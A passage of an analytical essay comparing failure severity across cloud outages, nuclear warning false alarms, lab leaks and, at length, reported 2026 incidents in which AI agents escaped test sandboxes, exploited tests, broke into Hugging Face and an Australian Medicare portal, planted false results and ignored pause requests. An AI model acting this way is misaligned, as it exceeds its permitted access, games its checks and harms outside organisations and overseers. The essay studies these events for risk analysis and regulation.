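4. The other copy deleted the old list, which was now the one in use. No addresses remained, and none of the copies could repair the error.

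This is very close to Perrow's idea of a system accident. The failure also required redundancy, because a single copy could not have interfered with itself in this way. AWS would not necessarily have been better off with one copy, though, since that copy could have failed by itself.

Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. DynamoDB was working normally by 2:40, but the wider disruption lasted until 2:20 that afternoon, so about 80 percent of it came after the original failure was over.

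The first failure caused the rest. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to reconnect to all of them, but there were so many that the attempts expired before they could finish. New attempts then joined the queue, much as requests piled up at Waymo's support centre. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers needed until 5:28 a.m. to restore the connections by limiting new work and restarting parts of the system.

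Next, a backlog of network settings left newly started virtual machines without proper connections. Automatic health checks, which were meant to limit the effects of a failure, made this one worse. They treated some of the new machines as faulty and took working equipment out of service, which left less capacity for customers. Engineers turned off this safeguard at 9:36 a.m.

Separation limited the damage in other ways. Virtual machines that were already running kept running, and customers with copies of their databases in other regions could still use those copies. But some customers in other regions could not sign in, or could not query a different database, because those functions relied on Northern Virginia.

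No new release triggered the outage, so a staged release would not have prevented it. Complexity explains how the outage started and much of why it lasted so long, but the number of customers affected depended on how many relied on the same region. A small company with the same faulty software could have had an equally confusing failure that hardly anyone else noticed.

Concentration also made the repair faster. AWS's engineers could fix the addresses once for everyone who used them, while CrowdStrike's customers had to repair many of their machines one at a time and took ten days to get nearly all of them working again.

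## Nuclear weapons and pathogen laboratories

Engineers can fix an outage like Amazon's, but a small fault in a nuclear warning system or a pathogen laboratory could help start a war or an epidemic that nobody can undo, and most of the victims would live far from the equipment that failed. Both technologies are dual-use. Reactors and bombs rely on the same physics, and a laboratory that grows a microbe to make a vaccine could also grow it for a weapon.

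### How the American warning system worked

In 1979 the United States watched for Soviet missiles with radar and with satellites that detected the heat of rocket engines. NORAD, the joint air-defence command of the United States and Canada, analysed the data inside a mountain in Colorado. It sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre and its backup, and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. The satellites and one type of radar also sent their data directly to all these posts.

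Officers had little time to check a warning. A land-based Soviet missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could have taken less. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a false alarm on 3 October 1979. The Pentagon phoned William Odom, a White House military aide, to tell him that a submarine off Oregon had apparently launched a missile. Odom said the call made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. Radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

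When the data were ambiguous, duty officers at the command posts held a conference. They held 147 conferences about possible threats in 18 months, in addition to 3,703 routine ones, according to Hart and Goldwater's report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Only four events, including the falling rocket, led to a conference with more senior officials. None led to a conference at the highest level, which would have included the president.

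### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack, intended for testing, appeared on NORAD's live displays. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. In a memo to President Carter, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained that officers at SAC and the Pentagon recognised the mistake because they noticed within a minute that the satellites and radar were working normally but had detected no launches.

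Brown wrote that officials conclusively judged the alarm false in less than six minutes, but the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says the test data ran for three minutes and NORAD needed eight to be confident there was no attack. Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, the latter without the president aboard. Brown reported that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

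Newspapers blamed the false alarm on a staff member who loaded the wrong tape. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), this was a distortion, because test software had somehow transferred the simulated attack to the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, the government spent $16 million on a separate test site, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

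### The faulty chip

The alarms of 1980 came from messages that NORAD constantly sent to the other posts to check the communication lines. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip, which cost 46 cents, replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. Brown described the results to Carter in Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980):

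| 1980 | False display | Duration | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 missiles at SAC, 9,000 at the Pentagon's backup post | 6 seconds | None |
| 3 June | 2, then 200, then 2,020 at SAC; 200, then 220 at the Pentagon | About 32 minutes until the conference ended | Bomber crews started engines; the Pacific command aircraft took off |
| 6 June | 2,000 at SAC, 6 at the Pentagon, 2,020 at the backup post | 17 minutes until SAC ended its alert | Bomber crews started engines |

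Officers realised within minutes that the data were wrong, and they could reject the warning without knowing about the chip. The sensors had detected no missiles, the posts were showing different numbers, and the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

Finding the cause took longer. NORAD's display received its data by another route, so its staff could not see the false numbers they were sending out. After the alarm of 3 June, engineers changed the software to recognise the error if it happened again. They then ran the system in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. It recurred on 6 June, but the new software did not catch it at once, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

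NORAD's warning system was complex, with 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions. But GAO judged the computer alarms of 1979 and 1980 preventable and blamed faulty procedures and too few checks on outgoing messages. A chip that changed a few digits would have been harmless if the messages used to test the lines had not looked like attack warnings. NORAD changed the format of the test messages, but GAO later found that the system was still producing false reports.

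### Did the safeguards work?

Scott Sagan used such incidents to test Perrow's theory against high-reliability research. In *Limits of safety*, a summary of his argument, he writes that adding safety devices to a complex organisation often creates hidden common-mode failures. In one of his best-known examples, a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in 1968 near the American warning radar at Thule, Greenland. It was watching the base so that commanders could tell a broken communication link from a Soviet attack. If one of its bombs had exploded and destroyed the radar, this safety measure would itself have produced false signs of an attack.

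In *The limits of safety*, Sagan also blames political manoeuvring, cover-ups and incomprehension for limiting what people have learned from these incidents. The alarms give some support to this. Brown told Carter that officials would be "brutally honest internally" but should fix the computers with as little publicity as possible. After the 1979 alarm, American diplomats wrongly told NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert. Much of the evidence about these alarms stayed secret for decades, whereas air-crash investigators publish their findings.

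The obvious reply is that officers caught every false alarm. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the "total system worked properly" because people corrected the machines' mistakes, and Brown credited the separate paths by which warnings reached the command posts. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, looked at 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been careful. Chatham House argues instead, in *Too Close for Comfort*, that the world has been lucky and that individuals sometimes prevented disaster by disobeying protocol.

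The separate data paths helped in 1979 and 1980, which counts against a general suspicion of redundancy. However, four serious alarms without a disaster are weak evidence of safety. If each such alarm had a one in five chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war all four times would still be 41 percent. With 100 alarms, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a war, the chance of avoiding war every time would be 37 percent. The record is also biased, because a war would have left far fewer people to study the alarm that caused it.

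The circumstances were favourable too. Sagan points out that officers might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if the two countries had been in a crisis. Soviet officers might also have seen American bombers getting ready and prepared their own forces, which the Americans could have taken as confirmation of an attack. The failure would then have spread between two systems that shared no equipment. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction, an American official could not rule it out.

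Complexity probably made false alarms more frequent, but it does not explain how much harm one could do. The number of warheads largely determines how many people a nuclear war would kill, and the missiles' short flight time limits how long anyone has to find a mistake. Some critics have therefore proposed taking land-based missiles off high alert. This would loosen the coupling between a warning and a launch, but the countries that own the missiles would risk losing them in a real attack.

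### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

Some military software failures have killed people. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses the case to argue that Perrow and the high-reliability researchers both begin their analysis too late, when the military is already using the software.

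The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, which it could not store exactly in binary. Each count was off by about a ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the error had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the battery looked for the missile in the wrong place.

Ding says this was not a normal accident, because specialists understood the fault and had already written a correction. They had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect soldiers to run the computer for so long without restarting it. He blames the distance between the soldiers and the contractor that wrote the software, and says a better army culture could not have prevented the failure. This last claim goes too far, because restarting the computer removed the error, and clear instructions about how often to restart it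 would have been enough.

*An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) gives an example that fits Perrow's theory better. A navy pilot, following his test instructions, aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was blocking the dummy, so the software instead fired a live missile that was in a better position. The software worked as its designers intended, but apparently nobody had known that it could combine with the test instructions in this way.

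Ding and Leveson disagree about the remedy. Ding thinks the military should develop software in small steps and have soldiers try it early, because testing usually comes so late that a bad design is too expensive to change. Leveson says engineers must settle the requirements of safety-critical software before they build it, and calls the arguments for skipping this step "nonsensical". For nuclear command, she wants as little software as possible and no AI. The two positions are partly compatible, since soldiers could help write the requirements. Ding's evidence is limited, because it comes from four cases and only one, the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, shows his preferred method working.

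The danger at Dhahran came from an explosive warhead, and the Patriot's failure removed a defence against it. The death toll was high because the warhead hit a building full of soldiers. Even a working Patriot might not have saved them, since critics later argued that Patriots had destroyed few of the Scud warheads they were fired at.

### Sverdlovsk

Seven months before the simulated attack appeared at NORAD, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. According to Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, workers had removed an air filter and the next shift started work without knowing it was missing. Alibek heard this from others, but no better account of the cause has come out.

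Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible, and Russia let in a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson. The team found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory to the edge of the city. Farm animals had died farther along the same line, and contaminated meat could hardly have produced that pattern.

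As at Bhopal, the number of deaths depended on how much escaped, where the wind carried it and who was there. The secrecy may also have caused deaths, because antibiotics work best against anthrax when given early, and local doctors did not know at first what they were treating. If Alibek is right, complexity had little to do with the accident, which resulted from two simple failures, a missing filter and a poor handover between shifts.

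Anthrax almost never passes from one person to another, so the accident could harm only the people and animals that the spores reached.

### The 1977 influenza

In 1977, an influenza virus spread around the world. China detected it in May, and the Soviet Union had detected it by November. It mostly infected people under about 26, because older people had been exposed to similar viruses before that type disappeared in 1957. A widely used but rough estimate is that the pandemic killed 700,000 people.

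The influenza virus that spread in 1977 was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza viruses mutate constantly, so one that had been infecting people for 27 years should have changed a great deal. Most researchers have concluded that somebody had kept it frozen, but they disagree about how it got out.

The virus may have escaped from a laboratory. The World Health Organization rejected this possibility at the time because the laboratories concerned reported that they had never kept the virus or had not worked with it for years. Their reports are weak evidence, since a laboratory that had caused a pandemic would have had a strong reason to deny it.

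The other main possibility is a vaccine trial. The virologist Peter Palese wrote in 2004 that a leading Chinese colleague, Chu Chi-Ming, had told him of trials in which researchers exposed several thousand military recruits to live virus. In 2015 the biosecurity researchers Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall judged a vaccine trial, or vaccine development that went wrong, more likely than a simple laboratory escape. They noted that the virus appeared in several parts of China at nearly the same time. No records of such a trial have been found, so the question remains open.

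The answer matters for prevention, because better air filters and gloves would not stop researchers from deliberately giving people a virus they wrongly believe is harmless. It matters less for severity, because once the virus was spreading, the death toll no longer depended on whether it had come from a freezer or a trial.

### Why contagion removes the limit

The branching model of cascades also describes epidemics, if R is the average number of people each infected person infects. For anthrax, R is close to zero, so the number of cases is roughly the number of people the release infects.

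An outbreak with R above 1 can keep growing until people change their behaviour, health workers stop it or too few people are left to infect. In a simple model where everyone mixes at random and nobody starts out immune, a virus with R = 1.5 eventually infects about 58 percent of the population, or 5.8 million people in a country of ten million. The total is almost the same whether the laboratory accident infected one person or 100.

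A tank of toxic gas can poison only as many people as its contents allow. A failure as simple as a torn glove can let a virus out of a laboratory, and because the virus multiplies in the people it infects, the amount in the laboratory doesn't limit the harm. The limits are the size of the world's population, the severity of the disease and how well people respond.

Slow diagnosis also does more harm in an epidemic than in a steady leak. If the number of infections doubles every three days, a three-week delay multiplies it by 128.

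Most escapes of contagious agents still end quickly. With R = 1.5 and the Poisson assumption used earlier for cascades, an outbreak that starts with one person has a 42 percent chance of dying out without intervention. Health workers can raise that chance by tracing and isolating contacts. In 1978 a photographer at the University of Birmingham in England died of smallpox, which probably came from a laboratory in her building, but her mother was the only other person infected. In 2004 an escape of the SARS virus from a Beijing laboratory led to nine cases and one death. If the 1977 pandemic did begin with researchers, the sizes of these outbreaks have an extremely heavy tail, and an average of the small ones would be almost useless for estimating the risk.

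### Two routes to the same harm

The release at Sverdlovsk was an accident, but the laboratory was preparing anthrax for use as a weapon. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such work. If its army had sprayed the same spores over an enemy city, that would have been misuse, and the equipment would have worked as intended.

Research meant to protect people can also be misused. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory. He died before he could stand trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from. If the FBI was right, the attack required no break-in or equipment failure at the laboratory.

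Dual use therefore adds a second way for the same material to cause harm. Suppose a group of laboratories averages one accidental release every 100 years and one deliberate release every 200 years. That is three releases in 200 years, or about one every 67 years. Perfect air filters would prevent the accidental releases but not the deliberate ones.

Misuse may also do more harm than an accident with the same material. Luck with the wind or the time of day limits the harm from many accidents, but an attacker can choose the time and place. Past accidents may therefore be a poor guide to how much harm misuse could do.

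Precautions against accidents can make theft more likely. Two people working together in a laboratory can catch each other's mistakes, but each extra person with access could also steal something. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of doing so, the annual chance of a theft is about one in 500 with 20 people and one in 100 with 100 people. Sagan similarly warns in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards at nuclear sites might mean less security. Bunn replies in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that this only shows managers should think carefully about the number of guards. It doesn't show that extra guards would bring no substantial benefit. Bunn seems right, since the effect of adding a guard depends on whether that guard is more likely to stop a theft than to take part in one.

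## Advanced AI systems

The harm an AI model can do depends mostly on which computers and people it can reach, because the model itself contains no explosive, poison or microbe. In 2026, several frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, broke into other organisations' computers while their developers were testing them. These incidents are some of the first evidence of the harm such a failure can cause.

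### In what sense AI is complex

A frontier model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which the training process adjusts automatically. Nobody can inspect these parameters and reliably predict what the model will do in a new situation. Models are complex mainly because they are hard to understand, rather than because they have many parts. A brick wall also has many parts, but it is easy to understand how they fit together.

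AI systems become harder to understand when developers connect models to tools. An AI agent is a model that can act over many steps, for example by running programs or searching the web, so its behaviour also depends on everything it can read or operate. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating a large model as a single component, because this only hides the many components, inputs and human choices inside it.

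A group of agents can be more complex than any one of them. Isolated agents cannot affect one another, but if 1,200 agents can all exchange messages, any of 719,400 pairs may interact. The model inside each agent is the same in both cases, so the size of the model does not reflect the added complexity.

### Perrow's theory applied to AI

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and governance, applied Perrow's theory of normal accidents to AI in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018). He argued that even AI built for a narrow task is prone to these accidents when it is opaque, connected to other systems and used in competitive conditions. Such failures can cascade quickly, and people may not detect them in time. Competition matters because it gives developers a reason to put performance ahead of caution.

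In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) consider AI systems already highly complex. They expect different algorithms to interact directly as AI spreads, which would make the systems tightly coupled, and conclude that a normal accident is only a matter of time. This forecast has no date, so it is as hard to refute as Perrow's. They also expect that nobody will be able to predict how much harm these systems can do, but that doesn't mean the harm will be large.

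Kroll and colleagues agree with Perrow that failure is a normal behaviour of a system, but they reject the view that Chernobyl, Bhopal and the Challenger explosion were freak accidents caused by unforeseeable interactions. They argue that people knew about the hazards and did not act, for social, political and economic reasons. They say the same conditions, including constant rush, weak internal controls and a culture that discourages bad news, are widespread in information technology.

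Kroll and colleagues also write that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have redesigned the system, which is in some tension with this. Both statements can be true of the same accident if some people know about each hazard but nobody with the power to act sees how the hazards combine.

One of their AI examples, a healthcare model, involved no such combination. The model estimated how ill patients were from how much their care had cost. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. This one poor choice of measure could affect every patient the model assessed, and it is easy to explain, however complex the model was.

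The paper argues that good test results for a model do not establish that the whole system is safe. That is convincing, but it also rejects questions about risk from hypothetical future AI. It therefore leaves out how much more damage the same organisational mistake would do with a more capable model, which is an important part of severity.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another, and with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the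 road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates:

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity crashes an internal software service |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and agents set up a new message board |
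| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its own agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack. The investigation did not cover the extent of the damage or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, so the evidence on those points comes mainly from the two companies.

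The attack could not have improved the agents' test scores. Most of them had already obtained the correct answers by cheating, and OpenAI's version of the test did not check whether they had exploited the intended flaw. But according to a published paper about the test, an agent had to exploit that flaw as well as give a correct answer. The agents' written reasoning shows that many kept working because of this rule, and the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked.

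The choice of tasks also mattered. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may have had no known solution. These 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

This is close to the kind of interaction Perrow describes. The agents used a software installation service as a message board and kept working on tasks they could not solve, and a paper misled them about the scoring. OpenAI's engineers repaired the crashed service without understanding what the agents had been doing with it, much as the Dali's crew restored power without knowing about the loose wire.

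Perrow would probably not have called it a system accident, though, because people had missed warnings. OpenAI admits that the leaders of its response to the July crash did not know what its staff had seen in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has tested that claim, but the missed warnings fit Kroll and colleagues' account better than Perrow's.

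### What the intrusion cost

The known direct damage was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, apparently connected with cybersecurity tests. OpenAI says that some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset, but that the incident did not affect its own customers' data or its products.

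Hugging Face rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and brought in outside specialists, but its disclosure does not give the cost of this work. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). The company instead demanded $100 million worth of computing power and full records of what the agents had done. Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. The $100 million is not an estimate of the damage, and it is only about 2 percent of the $5.4 billion that analysts attributed to the CrowdStrike outage.

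Indirect costs were probably much larger. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI says the work on safeguards came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research" but does not give a sum.

The company then began searching its old records for other incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the search covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, six months would cost about $90 million.

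Legal costs are harder to predict. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another plaintiff sued over the attack in September and that OpenAI calls the suit meritless. Fifteen US states demanded explanations (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California sued on 16 November and is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court found that both defendants committed one violation in each of 80 alleged incidents, the total would be $400,000, less than the cost of one day of OpenAI's search. But a court could count violations differently, and an order to change how the company tests its models could cost far more.

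As with the 737 MAX, much of the expense came from the response, because a fault in one copy was a reason to check all the others. But OpenAI paused only some of its training and could restart work in stages, while every MAX was grounded for about 20 months.

### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's tests

An earlier failure became known only because of the Hugging Face attack. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records or personal information, deleted data or kept access to the portal.

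Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows how long the news took to reach the government. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach happened. The email went to a public inbox, where staff noticed it the next day. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

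OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry and described the Medicare breach as "not super-sophisticated". The breach apparently involved only one agent and one vulnerable website, rather than many agents or an elaborate cascade. The Australian government responded with a taskforce and a review of its computer systems.

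Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had similar failures. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, the company has described incidents in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. Information Age reports that Anthropic's agents have also hacked other organisations' websites. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records for breaches of Australian government websites and told the inquiry that it had found none.

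### Slow detection

OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack, and its staff had seen the first warnings about eight weeks earlier. Complexity explains little of this delay. OpenAI already had software that reads agents' written reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

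The delay made the failure worse, though probably more for OpenAI than for Hugging Face. Over two days the agents expanded their access from one Hugging Face server to several groups of servers. Hugging Face detected and removed them without knowing whose they were, so OpenAI's delay after 13 July probably added little to the damage there. But agents kept spreading through OpenAI's own research network until 19 July and gained full control of one group of machines.

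In Australia, the agent had apparently finished with the Medicare portal long before anyone noticed, so the late detection probably did no further direct harm, but it did make the political response worse. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was deeply disappointed by the delay in telling his government. When OpenAI agents later hacked a New South Wales government system, the company reported it within 48 hours.

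AI agents work quickly, which leaves people little time to respond. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, an average of about 2.4 a minute. California alleges in its complaint that in another incident, on 20 September, OpenAI detected an escaped agent within minutes but let the run continue for two hours. At July's average rate, a group of agents could take almost 300 actions in that time. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, in which time agents could still take about 70 actions at the same rate.

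AI can also interfere with diagnosis in a way that a reactor cannot. At Three Mile Island, the design of a light misled the operators. In the Hugging Face investigation, more than 7 percent of the transcripts contained false results that agents had deliberately inserted. Greenblatt reports that these were obvious tests and that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Still, investigators can trust a record less if the system they are studying can alter it.

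In other respects, AI made diagnosis easier. Investigators could read the agents' reasoning, which showed why many of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the analysis, so the company had to use a model it could run on its own computers. A safety measure had hindered the response, as Amazon's health checks did during its outage.

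### Many copies of one model

Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran the same research model, so if one tended to cheat, the others probably did too. This makes the attack partly a common-cause failure. But copies of an AI model do not all behave alike, because they have different tasks and read different messages. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the message board did not join the attack, and some wrote that it was unethical. CrowdStrike's faulty file, by contrast, crashed millions of computers in the same way.

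The agents became more dangerous when they shared what they had found. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way into an outside system. If they cannot communicate, an average of 1.2 will get in. If they can, there is a 70 percent chance that at least one will find a way in, in which case perhaps 700 others will follow. The average number of intruders rises to about 490, although no agent has become more capable. These numbers are invented, but Greenblatt describes a similar case in which one agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face and hundreds were using it within hours.

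Communication also changed what individual agents did. In one exchange, an agent reasoned that it should not harm a real system and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as permission. This is good evidence that interactions can make a failure worse, because the first agent might have stopped if tested alone.

The harm did not grow in proportion to the number of agents, however. Seven hundred intruders in one company may all look at the same few files. OpenAI also found that the agents interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to pause, so larger groups were not always more effective.

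### Links to outside systems

OpenAI's tests were supposed to have no internet access, but the internal service that crashed on 4 July had a limited connection for downloading software, and the agents used it to reach other organisations. Without any outside connection, the agents could have damaged OpenAI's test system and wasted its computing time, but nobody else would have been affected.

This connection supports the idea that links to other systems can make a failure more severe. It also shows that AI agents, unlike most of the other technologies, can find and open connections that nobody intended to give them. When a power line fails, its load moves along lines that engineers have already built, and a tank holds only as much poison as its owner puts in. A list of the systems a developer has connected to an agent, however, may greatly understate what the agent can reach.

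An AI system's access to other systems is part of its hazard, but each new connection also makes the whole system harder to understand, which blurs the distinction between hazard and complexity. In the Hugging Face attack, both increased while the agents were running, so measuring them at the start of the test would have underestimated both.

### How severe the failures have been

The reports of these incidents mention no deaths or injuries. No AI failure has come close to the cost of Fukushima, and none of the 2026 intrusions caused as much disruption as the CrowdStrike outage, which resulted from a missing check on the length of a list. A frontier model is far harder to understand than a file of detection rules, so complexity alone does not determine severity.

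Small losses are only weak evidence that future losses will be small. The agents at Hugging Face had enough access to do much more damage than they did. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's technical investigation, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents were looking for answers and information about a test. A person with the same access who wanted to destroy data or demand a ransom could have caused a much larger loss.

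The number of known incidents also doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is. According to International Business Times UK, California says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents, although it had made only 27 public. The figure is not a count of successful attacks. Even if it were, and one such incident in 100 were catastrophic, there would still be a 45 percent chance of seeing no catastrophe among the first 80. That calculation assumes the incidents are independent, and incidents involving the same model may not be.

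These counts also cannot yet be used as evidence that AI failures are becoming more frequent. OpenAI is reviewing agent tests back to November 2025, so it will find incidents that nobody noticed when they happened. Information Age reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. As with small nuclear accidents in the United States, a longer list may be partly due to better reporting.

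### Capability and complexity

A model's capability is what it can do, such as finding a flaw in a program or planning a long series of steps. Capability is different from complexity, though people often expect the two to rise together. A model that can break into more secured systems than its predecessor can do more harm, even if engineers understand both models equally well.

OpenAI says the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol. GPT‑5.6 Sol also took part but accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. The comparison is rough, but if scale is the measure of complexity, the two models were about equally complex, so complexity cannot explain the difference. The investigators called the research model "highly-persistent", which suggests that its tendency to keep trying mattered more.

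This is not a fair test, because OpenAI may have run fewer copies of GPT‑5.6 Sol or given them less time to reason. The models may also have differed in ways their size doesn't show. But it does suggest that capability is not enough to explain a failure either, and that what a model tends to do with its capability also matters.

Added complexity sometimes made failures rarer. OpenAI later tested its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. With the instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT normally uses, that tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100. These layers add parts to the system, as collision-avoidance equipment does to an airliner. They can make attacks less frequent, but an agent that got past all of them could still do as much harm as before.

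Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, compares the attack with the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. The worm, a student's program, spread across the early internet in 1988. It was far smaller and simpler than a frontier model, yet it disabled about 6,000 computers by the usual rough estimate. It spread so widely because it could copy itself and many computers had the same weaknesses.

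OpenAI reports that as models have become more capable, their ways of cheating have become more complex. A weak model may look up an answer on a public website, which is easy to recognise, while a stronger one may combine several flaws in a way the developers did not know was possible. If this pattern continues, the failures of more capable models will be able to do more damage and will take people longer to understand.

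Developers could separate these effects better than the operators of most other technologies can. In a sealed simulation, they could run the same model with one agent or 1,000, with and without communication, and with more or fewer links to simulated outside systems. They could repeat the test with a more capable model and compare the damage. Such tests would be much cheaper than building reactors of different designs, and developers could run them thousands of times. They would still face Downer's problem of making a test resemble real use, and an agent may also behave differently if it recognises the simulation.

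## What the cases imply for rules on dual-use AI

Some researchers and lawmakers want developers to prove that a frontier model is safe before they release it. The argument for such advance rules has four steps:

1. One failure of advanced AI could be extremely costly.
2. Society therefore cannot rely on learning from accidents.
3. Developers would not bear the full cost of a failure, so they have too little reason to prevent it.
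4. Developers should therefore have to show that a model is safe before they release it.

### How costly one failure could be

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) cites warnings from the heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at about 10 to 25 percent. It also cites Perrow for the claim that a system's risk of catastrophic failure often depends on how complex and tightly coupled it is.

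Perrow's theory is a weak basis for strict rules, because he treats the ability to kill many people as separate from complexity and coupling. An AI model is most dangerous if it can reach important systems or help someone make a weapon. A model that can do neither might do little harm, even if it is just as hard to understand.

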